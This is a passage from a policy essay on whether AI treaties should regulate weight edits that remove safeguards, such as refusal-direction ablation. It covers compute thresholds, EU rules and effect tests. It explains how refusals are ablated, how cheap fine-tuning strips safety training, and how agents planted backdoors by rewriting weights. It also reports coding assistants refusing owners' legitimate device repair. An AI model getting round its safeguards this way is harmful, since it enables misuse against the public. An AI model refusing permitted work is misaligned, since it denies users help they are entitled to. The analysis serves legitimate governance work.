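The pairs also differ in size, architecture and training, and Young did not measure which of these mattered. The comparison offers little guidance about the largest models, which are far bigger than any in the pairs.

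### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to protect its refusals. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

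Removing the refusal direction should achieve little on such a model, as with the smallest programming model in the SQL injection experiment, which already complied with requests but lacked the skill to carry them out. Filtering therefore addresses both fine-tuning and weight edits, which none of the refusal-based defences in the INSEP comparison did.

Filtering the training data does not stop people from giving a model dangerous information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out specialised virology papers and still have a good general assistant, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. In cybersecurity, where open-weight models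 already have dangerous skills, developers would still have to rely heavily on refusals.

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining and apply the other defences before release, so all of these defences depend on their cooperation. The defences could make editing future models less rewarding, which would leave less for a treaty to do. But they would not protect capable models that people have already downloaded, or new models whose developers decide the defences aren't worth using.

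## Whether a treaty on AI training should cover safeguard removal

If built-in defences are not enough, an agreement might have to cover the edits themselves. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Drafters exempt weight changes made without learning because they think such changes do not affect the treaty's aim.
2. Some of these changes remove safeguards.
3. The treaty's aim depends partly on those safeguards.
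4. An exemption defined only by method allows edits that remove them.
5. The exemption must therefore exclude safety-relevant edits, meaning weight changes that materially weaken a safeguard, whatever method produced them.

The evidence on refusal-direction ablation settles premise 2, and premise 4 is close to true by definition. Premise 1 fairly explains why drafters would want the exemption, but the belief behind it is wrong about more than refusals. *AI backdoors meet their match as agents read inside models* (Linford, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents hid backdoors, which are secret triggers that change a model's behaviour, in models that handle images and text. They did this by rewriting the models' weights, for under $30 and with no training run. Another agent caught every backdoor, but a method-based exemption would have allowed the edits.

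The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that covering these edits would prevent enough harm to justify the burden. Most objections are to this assumption. Premise 3 is the weakest of the four, and whether it holds depends on the treaty's purpose.

### Treaties that limit capability

Some proposals are meant to stop AI from becoming much more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first article forbids developing superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs and restrict research on better algorithms. The main concern is that humans could lose control of such a system,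 and protection against misuse is presented as a further benefit.

Removing the refusals from an existing model does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence, so premise 3 mostly does not hold here. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They think governments can feasibly prevent only large modifications made through further training.

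However, premise 3 could become true later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise once certain conditions are met. Each increase would permit more capable models, whose misuse could do more harm. Better algorithms would have a similar effect even under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. Their research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but might not work perfectly.

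They also say that controls on training would no longer be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or could automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well, and refusals could support even a treaty only about capability. For example, if developers trained models to refuse to help with prohibited AI research, removing those refusals would directly undermine the treaty.

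### Treaties that permit models on condition that they are safe

Other proposals allow powerful models if they pass an inspection. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, audit every model above a compute threshold. States would pause development of any model that the institutes judged to pose an unacceptable risk of loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, would similarly base decisions about open release on demonstrated safety.

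Premise 3 is much more plausible for these treaties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, after which someone else overrides that training. It warns that such changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective. Many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also require companies to guard their weights, partly because a thief could remove the safety filters. It would be odd for a treaty to guard against thieves removing these filters but exempt anyone else who does.

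Still, it matters why the auditors approved a model. They might have found that it lacked a dangerous ability, or that it had the ability but its safeguards kept people from using it. If it lacks the ability, removing its refusals does little harm. But the auditors would have to be sure they had measured the model's ability and not its willingness. The two are easy to confuse, as in the SQL injection experiment.

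The treaty's aim depends on refusals if auditors approve a model because of them, but careful auditors would not approve an open-weight release on that basis. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that developers of open-weight models should do extra testing because bad actors can remove the safety protections. OpenAI did similar testing on its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that the resulting copies did not reach its threshold for high capability. If every open-weight model had to pass a good test of this kind, removing its refusals later would create only a risk that the auditors had already accepted.

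Premise 3 is therefore strongest for hosted models, even though most refusal-direction ablation involves open-weight ones. Auditors might approve a hosted model because it refuses to help with weapons, and the company might then edit out those refusals for one customer. Under a method-based exemption, the edit would not count as training or require a new audit, so the company could offer a model that no auditor would have approved.

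The premise also holds for models published before the treaty, which nobody tested under its rules. It partly holds even for audited open-weight models, because audits miss things. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

### Prompting and cheap fine-tuning achieve the same result

When Arditi and colleagues described their method in an online post in 2024, they argued that it created no new risk because people could already fine-tune refusals away cheaply. Later evidence supports this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a hosted OpenAI model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safety training. Attackers can also leave the weights alone and rephrase their requests. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled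 attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If these routes stay open, extending a treaty to weight editing might barely slow a determined attacker.

Prompting is an imperfect substitute for editing weights. If the ten attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt. The edited Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 85% of harmful requests, with no clever wording needed. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and tests. One person can also edit a model and share it with thousands of others who have no skill in attacking models. One commenter on the 2024 post inferred from the enthusiastic response that the method let people do something new, or at least do it faster.

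Fine-tuning is a closer substitute. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (5\times10^{4}) \approx 2\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for one pass through the data. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring only above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which is roughly 500,000 times as much. A treaty that covered refusal-direction ablation but ignored fine-tuning on this scale would achieve very little. The objection is therefore a good reason to cover small training runs that remove safeguards too. It is a much weaker reason to exempt both.

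### Base models without refusals are already public

For many open-weight model families, anyone can download the base model, which has had no refusal training. If the base model already contains the dangerous knowledge, removing the refusals from its chat version makes no new knowledge available. This argument concerns marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds to that posed by existing models and other technologies.

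The main reply to this objection is that an edited chat model is more useful than a base model, because it follows instructions and keeps the skills it gained in post-training. The objection also applies only where the developer has published the base model. A treaty that permits models only if they are safe could require future base models to pass the same audit.

Bengio and colleagues also warn more generally that small marginal risks can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable. The objection is most convincing for older model families whose base versions are public and whose post-training added little.

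### Refusal is not the safety property that matters most

One commenter under the 2024 post was disappointed that researchers concerned about human extinction were treating refusals as a safety issue. The commenter argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or is at most misaligned with a company's censorship policy. On this view, the important question is whether a far more capable system would deceive people or escape their control, and a model's refusal to write a phishing email is almost no evidence about that.

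A member of the research team agreed with part of this. The researcher described the work as mainly a test of interpretability methods, and said that refusals had little to do with whether a model might be deceptive but were important for preventing misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The researcher doubted that any model of the time could provide such help. Misuse has since become less hypothetical, at least in cybersecurity, where an open-weight model has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

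Other commenters pointed out that some refusals protect the user rather than enforce company policy. For example, an AI agent's owner wants it to refuse a hidden instruction on a web page to send private data to a stranger. An AI system with real authority must also refuse orders from people who have no right to give them. Nobody has shown how far ablation weakens these refusals.

A treaty that lists malicious use among the risks it covers has reason to cover safeguard removal. If the treaty is concerned only with superintelligence, it doesn't need to, because it can achieve its aim even if no model ever refuses a harmful request.

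### A ban would be unenforceable and would discredit the treaty

Anyone with a suitable computer can edit a model at home. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that popular tools run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where no one monitors them. If thousands of people openly broke a ban on safeguard removal without consequence, governments might start to doubt the treaty's other rules. A ban could also make matters worse. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. Part of the evidence comes from export controls on chips, which are much harder to move than files of weights. Smugglers still evaded those controls, moving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia hardware in under eight months.

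This is a strong objection to banning private edits, but a treaty could be narrower. Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer such weapons but doesn't ban testing them. A rule on safety-relevant edits could likewise cover publishing an edited model or selling access to it, but not what people do on their own machines. A treaty can also survive imperfect compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. The comparison has limits, since a nuclear programme is much harder to hide than an edited model.

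If a treaty exempted these edits, countries could still ban them under their own laws, but national laws do little about weights hosted abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

### Legitimate users need models without refusals

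People have several good reasons to remove refusals:

- **Red-teaming.** Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses cannot measure what it is able to do while it refuses to try. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss depended on adversarially modified copies.
- **Research.** Nobody could have learned how refusal works, or compared defences against its removal, without removing it.
- **Excessive refusal.** Models also refuse reasonable requests. Linford (2026), in *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices*, reports that two coding assistants began refusing to help owners reverse-engineer their own devices. Both are hosted services, so a frustrated owner might well turn to an edited open-weight model. The edit usually reduces refusals of harmless requests as well, as Young found.
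- **Political censorship.** After the edit, the Qwen model that Ko tested stopped refusing questions about the Tiananmen crackdown. Linford also reports that the company Hirundo reduced a bias concerning China in 17 AI filters, which suggests that there is demand for such corrections.

Open weights have influential supporters, including NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The paper also notes that a 2024 US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, discuss a recent open letter on the importance of open-weight models. Gomes makes the case for open weights in poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs, so downloading a model is often the only realistic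 way to have one under local control.

Someone can support open weights without supporting the removal of safeguards. A rule on safety-relevant edits would still let people download a model, run it privately or adapt it to a local language. Gomes opposes restrictions on distribution, but calls it a regulatory blind spot that guardrail removal falls below the threshold for European rules on modified models.

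A treaty could deny these edits a blanket exemption without banning them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and a treaty could allow similar exceptions for accredited testers and researchers. Some professionals may also need these edits less than they expect. In the small models that David and Gervais tested, fine-tuning improved performance on authorised security work far more than ablation did.

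An authorisation system would work badly for hobbyists who just want fewer pointless refusals. Williams and colleagues note that people who modify models are numerous and diverse, and that regulation can burden the smallest of them most. They would consider direct rules only for those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Applying that limit here would exempt edits to weak models, and with them a great deal of harmless use.

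Political censorship is the hardest case for a treaty to handle. Different kinds of refusal partly rely on the same mechanism in a model, so an edit that removes political refusals will often remove refusals about weapons too. An edit that removed the political refusals but left the weapons refusals in place would not be relevant to safety, but governments may disagree about what counts as a safeguard. The council that runs the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body's decisions. A government with that veto could insist that refusing to discuss a massacre is a safeguard. The treaty would therefore have to name the harms it covers, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, instead of protecting every refusal a developer trains into a model.

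### Which premises survive

| Premise | Treaty that limits capability | Treaty that permits models on condition that they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes made without learning seem harmless to the aim | The belief is mostly correct | The belief is wrong for edits that remove safeguards |
| 2. Some of them remove safeguards | True | True |
| 3. The aim depends partly on those safeguards | Mostly false, unless permitted models could cause a catastrophe through use or automate AI research | True for hosted models approved because of their safeguards and for dangerous models published earlier; weak for open-weight models that auditors tested without refusals |
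| 4. A method-based exemption allows such edits | True, but does little damage | True |
| 5. The exemption must exclude them | Does not follow at present | Follows, if the rule also covers small training runs, names the harms and allows authorised work |

A single treaty can address both capability and behaviour. The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly limits capability, but inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs, and the treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying behaviour. If that body let a run continue partly because of how the model behaved, a later edit that changed the behaviour would undermine its decision. The exclusion could apply to those models even if the rest of the treaty ignored refusals.

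## Drawing the line by method or by computing power

An exclusion for safety-relevant edits needs a test for which edits it covers. The two tests closest to existing rules are based on how someone made a change and how much computation it took. Both are attractive because an official could apply them without judging how a model behaves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines them, but applying it to refusal-direction ablation shows problems with both.

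### The draft treaty's definition of a training run

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale searches over training settings that also update the weights. Post-training includes training that follows pre-training and any training of a model that existed before the treaty.

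Article IV then sorts training runs by size. It bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and post-training runs above $10^{23}$. Smaller runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP need inspectors' approval, and runs below that need no approval or oversight. Scher and colleagues set the $10^{22}$ threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform that many operations.

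Refusal-direction ablation is a computational process that changes parameters, but it is less clear whether it "optimizes" them or uses a search or learning method. On a narrow reading it does neither, because a formula sets the new weights once, without gradually reducing a loss. But the original method picks the best of many candidate directions, which is a search in the ordinary sense, so on a broad reading it does both. The only searches among the draft's examples are large-scale, but the list is not exhaustive.

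The treaty's purpose favours the narrow reading, since the edit brings nobody closer to superintelligence. Under this draft, the choice of reading makes no practical difference, because the edit is so far below $10^{22}$ FLOP that Article IV would not restrict it even if it were a training run. But anyone drafting a non-learning exemption would have to define learning, and would face the same ambiguity without a compute threshold to keep it from mattering.

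### What could count as learning

A drafter could use "learning" to mean at least four things: that a method uses gradients, optimizes something, searches among alternatives, or draws on data. The table applies each meaning to some hard cases. The last row is an ordinary form of compression that uses sample text to decide how to round the weights, and drafters would presumably want to exempt it.

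| Change to the model | Uses gradients | Optimizes | Searches | Draws on data | Training run under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of a difference of means | No | In effect | Only to choose a direction | Yes | Unclear |
| Least-squares edit (ROME, MEMIT) | Only to find target vectors | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Automated search over edit settings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
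| Low-rank edit optimized by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subtraction of a task vector | Only in earlier training | No | No | No | No |
| Ablation at run time | No | In effect | Only to choose a direction | Yes | No, the weights stay the same |
| Quantization guided by sample text | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Unclear |

The gradient test is the easiest to apply, and it exempts ordinary ablation. It would also exempt evolutionary methods, which make random changes to the weights and keep the ones that help. A developer could in principle train a whole model that way, so the words "other search/learning methods" close a loophole. The gradient test also gives odd results when gradients are used only indirectly. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a refusal direction while the model's weights stayed frozen. An editor could then remove that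 direction with the usual formula, so gradients would determine what the edit does without being used to change any weights.

A rule that covered only the search for an edit would miss everyone who reused the result. Suppose one person runs an automated search over hundreds of versions of an edit, then publishes the best direction and settings. A second person could apply them to a fresh copy of the model and end up with identical weights without searching for anything.

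A test based on whether a method uses data would cover ablation, which needs a few hundred prompts. It would also cover routine changes that the exemption is supposed to protect, such as quantization guided by sample text and most careful pruning, which uses sample text to find the weights that matter least. But it would miss subtracting a task vector, which needs no data once the vector exists.

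A treaty could cover task vectors by counting the training that produced them, but that rule would also cover merges and still would not cover ablation.

No definition based on weights covers run-time ablation. The model gives the same answers as it would after the weight edit, but its parameters stay the same, and the draft's definition of a training run requires a change to the parameters. A company that hosts a model could therefore remove the model's refusals at run time without making any change that a rule on weights could cover.

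A list of exempt methods, such as quantization, pruning and merging, might let drafters avoid defining learning, but it could exempt ways of weakening safeguards. Wei and colleagues removed safeguards by pruning, and merging a chat model with its own base model can also make it less cautious. A list of forbidden methods could miss the new variants of ablation that researchers keep publishing. The treaty's technical body could update that list, but adding methods would not separate the harmless and harmful uses of the same method.

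### Why "closed-form" is a weak boundary

It might seem simpler to exempt any change that comes straight from a formula. But formulas and gradient descent are often two routes to the same result. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, which anyone can find by adding the numbers and dividing by three. The mean is also the value of $m$ that minimizes the squared error

$$L(m) = (m-2)^2+(m-4)^2+(m-9)^2, \qquad L'(m) = 6m-30.$$

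Gradient descent from $m=0$ with a step size of 0.1 gives 3, then 4.2, 4.68 and 4.872, and keeps getting closer to 5. With a step size of $\tfrac16$, it reaches 5 in one step from any starting point, because $m-\tfrac16(6m-30)=5$. The averages that define a refusal direction are means of this kind, taken over vectors instead of single numbers.

The same is true of the edit to the weights. Take as the loss the squared size of whatever a matrix $W$ can write along the refusal direction $r$:

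$$L(W)=\tfrac12\lVert r^{\mathsf T}W\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(W)=r\,(r^{\mathsf T}W).$$

One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives

$$W-\nabla L(W)=W-r\,(r^{\mathsf T}W),$$

which is exactly the formula for ablation. In the earlier example with $r=(0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient for the column (2, 1) is (1.2, 1.6), the same vector that the projection subtracted.

So a person who removes a refusal direction could truthfully describe the edit as a projection or as one step of gradient descent. If the law exempted formulas but not training, the editor would call it a projection. An inspector with only the finished weights could not dispute this, because both procedures produce the same file. Defining training as repeated steps would not help much either. With a step size of $\tfrac12$, each step halves what is left along $r$, so ten steps remove 99.9% of it. Under that definition, those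 ten steps would count as training, but removing all of it in one step would not.

The distinction is still useful for large models. No known formula gives the weights of a capable language model directly from its training text, so developers have to approach them through a long series of small steps. The term "closed-form" therefore separates pre-training from small edits quite reliably, but it cannot separate one small edit from another, as an exemption for changes made without learning would require.

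### How much computation the edit takes

The computation for an edit is easy to estimate. Suppose an editor runs 512 prompts of 100 tokens each through a model with 70 billion weights. These inputs are illustrative, though 512 is twice the number of instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to compute their directions. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight when there is no gradient to compute, so recording the activations takes

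$$512 \times 100 \times 2 \times (7\times10^{10}) \approx 7\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is about 1.4 million times less than the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which monitoring would begin. Two H100s running at their full rated speed would finish this computation in less than four seconds. The editor would have to process about 71 billion tokens to reach the threshold.

The remaining steps also fall far below the threshold. Projecting the direction out of the matrices takes about four operations per weight, or at most $3\times10^{11}$ FLOP in total. Choosing among candidate directions takes longer, about an hour for the largest models in the 2024 experiments. Even eight H100s running at full speed for an hour would perform about $3\times10^{19}$ FLOP, some 350 times below the threshold. An automated search that tested 1,000 versions of the edit on 100,000 tokens each would take about $1.4\times10^{19}$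 FLOP.

A threshold based on computing power would also miss small-scale fine-tuning. The run on 100 harmful examples described earlier takes only about three times as much computation as recording the activations for ablation.

### Thresholds in other treaty proposals

Most other proposals set their thresholds higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight texts on international AI agreements. Four set limits on training compute: the draft by Scher and colleagues, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

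| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Separate rule for changes to trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Prohibits post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Requires a licence for changes that increase capability |
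| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Not specified |

Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. Their lowest limit, $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, is about the speed of 100 H100s, so someone editing weights on two chips would also be well below it.

The licence that Miotti and colleagues propose is the only rule in the table that does not depend on compute. It could apply to a change that takes very little compute, but only if the change makes the model more capable. As in the SQL injection experiment, whether ablation makes a model more capable depends on whether refusals count as failures. A developer who wanted to avoid the licence would say that the edit had added no capability, and most researchers would probably agree.

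### The European one-third criterion

The European Union already has a rule for people who modify models. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

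The guidelines treat a modification as an indication of significant change if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it would be $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The ablation in the earlier example uses about 300 million times less compute than this threshold. If a modifier cannot determine or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

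The one-third figure is only an indication, though, and the underlying test is how the modification affects the model. Removing a very capable model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk with almost no computation, and the guidelines' wording leaves room for the European Commission to treat the editor as a provider then. In its published answers to common questions, however, the Commission states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third of the original compute. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A case against someone who ablated a model is conceivable, but the Commission has given little sign that it would bring one.

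According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines imply that when a modification is too small to make the editor a provider, the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even though it did not make the change. Orrick sees an exception when someone places the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. Many edited copies appear online under the uploader's name, so this exception could matter more than the one-third criterion. But it rests on general EU product guidance, and it is unclear how far it extends to a hobbyist who gives a model away.

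Leaving the original provider responsible for these edits makes some sense. One of the Commission's reasons for placing duties on those who make large-scale modifications is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. Ablation is easy to foresee, so a developer can take it into account before releasing the weights. But this works only for developers subject to the Act, and it gives the person who makes the edit no reason to hold back.

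Under the guidelines, a merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train the models it was made from. If the same rule applies to modifications, averaging a model with a similar one could easily pass the one-third mark, because the second model's whole training would count, though the result might be safe. Ablation would stay far below the mark even if it removed every refusal.

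The Commission does not seem to have revised the criterion in 2026. The guidelines allow for amendments as technology changes, but in May 2026 the Commission was still offering only the text of 18 July 2025 for download. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. Those dates are probably mistakes, because the summary describes the same threshold for such models as the 2025 text, $10^{23}$ FLOP, and mentions no change to the rule on modifications. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

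### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, took another approach to definition. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant mainly models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with less than a certain amount of compute, copies combined with other software, and copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning.

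The last category would have included an ablated model, however little computation the edit took. Applying the bill also would not have required deciding whether ablation is a kind of learning. An edited copy would fall under fine-tuned copies if ablation counts as fine-tuning, and under copies with other modifications if it doesn't. A treaty could use the same approach so that no one gains by describing an edit one way rather than another.

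The category was extremely broad, since even a quantized copy would have counted as a derivative. That was tolerable because the bill placed its duties mainly on the developer of the original model, who had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone who compressed the model to fit on a laptop would have had no duties. If a treaty placed duties on people who edit models, the same definition would burden all of them.

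The bill also depended on compute because it covered a derivative only if it covered the original model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, about one-seventeenth of the bill's threshold. An edited copy of that model would have fallen outside the bill, despite its broad definition of a derivative.

### Why a lower threshold would not help

Compute thresholds work well for finding large training runs, including large-scale fine-tuning that gives an old model new abilities. Lowering the thresholds to cover safeguard removal would not work, as the rough figures in the table show. All but one of the activities listed involve a model with 70 billion weights, and the dataset sizes are illustrative.

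| Activity | FLOP | Removes safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a safety vector | $1.4\times10^{11}$ | Yes |
| Training a toy model with 10 million weights on 100 million tokens | $6\times10^{15}$ | No, it has none |
| Refusal-direction ablation with 512 prompts | $7\times10^{15}$ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | $2\times10^{16}$ | Yes |
| Quantization guided by 250,000 tokens of sample text | $3.5\times10^{16}$ | Usually not |
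| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of medical text | $4\times10^{18}$ | Sometimes, by accident |

No computing threshold can separate harmful changes from harmless ones, because the amount of computation a change takes has almost nothing to do with whether a safeguard survives it. A threshold low enough to cover ablation would also cover quantization and fine-tuning for a hospital, and a slightly lower one would cover a student's first experiment. Even the lower threshold would miss the subtraction of a safety vector, which takes about 50,000 times less computation than ablation.

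Also counting the computation used to train the original model would not solve this. An ablated copy of a large model would then exceed the threshold, but so would a quantized copy, because nearly all of the total would come from pre-training in both cases.

Enforcement would also fail long before the threshold got that low. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well inspectors could find computing facilities of different sizes. They concluded that facilities with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, chiefly because their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance from outside. No such method could find someone editing weights on two chips or a few consumer graphics cards.

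Watching known chips more closely would not reveal the edit either, because recording activations takes the same kind of computation as answering users' questions. A hosted model with 70 billion weights performs $7\times10^{15}$ FLOP each time it processes about 51,000 tokens, which a busy service does constantly.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. That reason does not apply to edits of existing models, since anyone who has both versions can test and compare them.

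## Drawing the line by effect or by purpose

Under an effect test, a treaty covers an edit if it makes the model less safe. Under a purpose test, it covers an edit made for a forbidden purpose. Researchers have proposed effect tests for the EU's AI Act, partly to compensate for weaknesses in its compute criterion. The best-known purpose test is in the treaty that bans chemical weapons. An AI treaty could combine the two, using effect to decide which edits lose the exemption and purpose to decide who may still make them.

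### Adding a scan of consequences to a compute threshold

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the EU's one-third compute criterion and adding a "consequence scan". They argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, since even minimal fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Afdideh and colleagues apply the same argument to knowledge editing and activation steering, which use almost no compute.

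The scan borrows from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and detectability. Either part of the test can make a modification substantial. Someone who exceeds the compute threshold normally becomes a provider with legal duties, and so does someone who stays below it if the scan reveals a major new risk. For example, connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would probably count as a substantial modification, while connecting it to an ordinary company archive usually would not.

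In Hacker and Holweg's view, jailbreaking a model by changing or bypassing the weights responsible for refusal is typically a substantial modification, however little compute it takes. Refusal-direction ablation fits that description. Whoever edits the weights would take on the AI Act's heavier safety duties if the change affected systemic risk, and otherwise mainly duties to document the change.

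This is a proposal, not settled law. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, says it is still unclear whether the Act's risk-based rule for modified high-risk systems also applies to general-purpose models.

A treaty would need something more precise, because the scan has no numerical limit and the people who modify a model would carry it out themselves. Hacker and Holweg also say that a modification is insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, as long as the reduced risks matter most for the intended purpose. Someone who edited a medical chatbot could use this to defend making it more accurate and less biased but also more willing to explain how to culture a pathogen. Elsewhere they say that a substantial increase in any one relevant risk is enough to make a modification substantial, which is the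 better rule for a treaty.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest two ways to measure the difference between a model before and after a change.

The method they prefer compares capability profiles, which score each model in four cognitive domains. If $C_o$ is the original model's list of scores and $C_a$ the altered model's, the distance between them is

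$$d(C_o,C_a)=\sum_{i}\lvert C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}\rvert .$$

Suppose the original scores are (5, 4, 3, 3). One change raises the first score to 6, and a later change raises the second to 5. Each step has a distance of 1, and the distance from the original to the final model is 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure because successive changes add up unless they reverse one another. A regulator who looked only at the largest change in any single score would get 1 after the first step and still 1 after the second.

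Their other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which adapts Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but a simpler version counts only their choices. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and choose the same option 90% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would share a wrong answer on about 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%, and the score is $(0.9-0.653)/(1-0.653)$, or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement.

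The capability profile would probably miss refusal-direction ablation, because the edit usually leaves ability scores almost unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues note more generally that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring propensities to future work. CAPA could detect lost refusals if someone wrote suitable questions. But both methods measure the size of a change, not its direction, so a model that had become more cautious could look as different from the original as one that had lost its safeguards.

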